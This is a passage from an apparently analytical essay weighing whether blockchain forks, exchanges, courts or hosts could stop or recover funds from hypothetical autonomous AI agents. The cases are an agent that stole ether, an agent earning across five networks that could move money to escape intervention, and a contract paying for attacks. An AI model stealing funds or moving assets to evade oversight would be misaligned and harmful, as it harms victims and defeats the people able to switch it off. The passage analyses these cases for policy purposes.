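| Time | Yes, while the agent leaves it there | Very little | Yes, until somebody earns the payments |
| Known addresses | Yes | Some of them | Yes |
| Large share of the currency | No, about 0.04% | No | No |
| Agreed wrongdoing | Yes | No | Yes |
| Victims to repay | Yes | No | No, since the victims never owned the ether |
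| A community able to decide | Doubtful | Five separate communities | Doubtful, unless fear unites it |
| Little harm to bystanders | Yes | Depends on where the money is | Yes |
| Likeliest intervention | Exchanges refuse the ether when it moves | Companies or a court act against the agent | The oracle refuses, or police arrest the attackers |

A fork probably wouldn't recover the ether the agent stole, because the sum is too small. Parity's customers had more than ten times as much at stake and couldn't persuade enough people to support a fork. If the agent had stolen 5.38 million ether instead, nearly all the conditions of 2016 would hold, and a fork would be a real possibility. Even then, it would work only if the agent failed to react to the published list or if the contract made it wait. The outcome could be different on Arbitrum, where the council took about the same amount, $71 million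 in ether, from Kelp's thief without a large share of the currency being at risk.

**The lawful earner** does not meet the condition of agreed wrongdoing. Juno's users did take tokens from a holder who had broken no rule in the code, but his tokens were on one small network and in accounts they could identify. Taking the agent's funds would require separate decisions by five networks. If each had an independent 30% chance of acting, all five would act about once in 400 cases. The true chance could be higher because one network's decision might encourage the others, but the agent could also move money away from the first network to start debating.

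This agent would be much easier to stop than its money, since its host could switch it off. If the agent shares its surplus with its developer, as Qu and colleagues expect early agents of this kind to do, that would also create a payment to trace.

**The contract that pays for attacks** would be the easiest of the three to target with a fork, even though nobody can change its code and it no longer needs the agent. It can pay only on the terms its author wrote, so it can't move its ether in response to developers' discussions or to its address being listed. The more completely the author gave up control, the more certain people can be of where the money will be.

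The small sum and the lack of anyone to repay are the obstacles to a hard fork, but fear might overcome both. Most people would still turn to the oracle's operators and the police first. If the operators were criminals and the attackers were out of reach, Ethereum's users would have to decide whether to intervene. They could remove the 1,000 ether, worth about $1.4 million, with a few lines of software. But if a government later gave them a list of other contracts to remove, they would have to explain why those were different.
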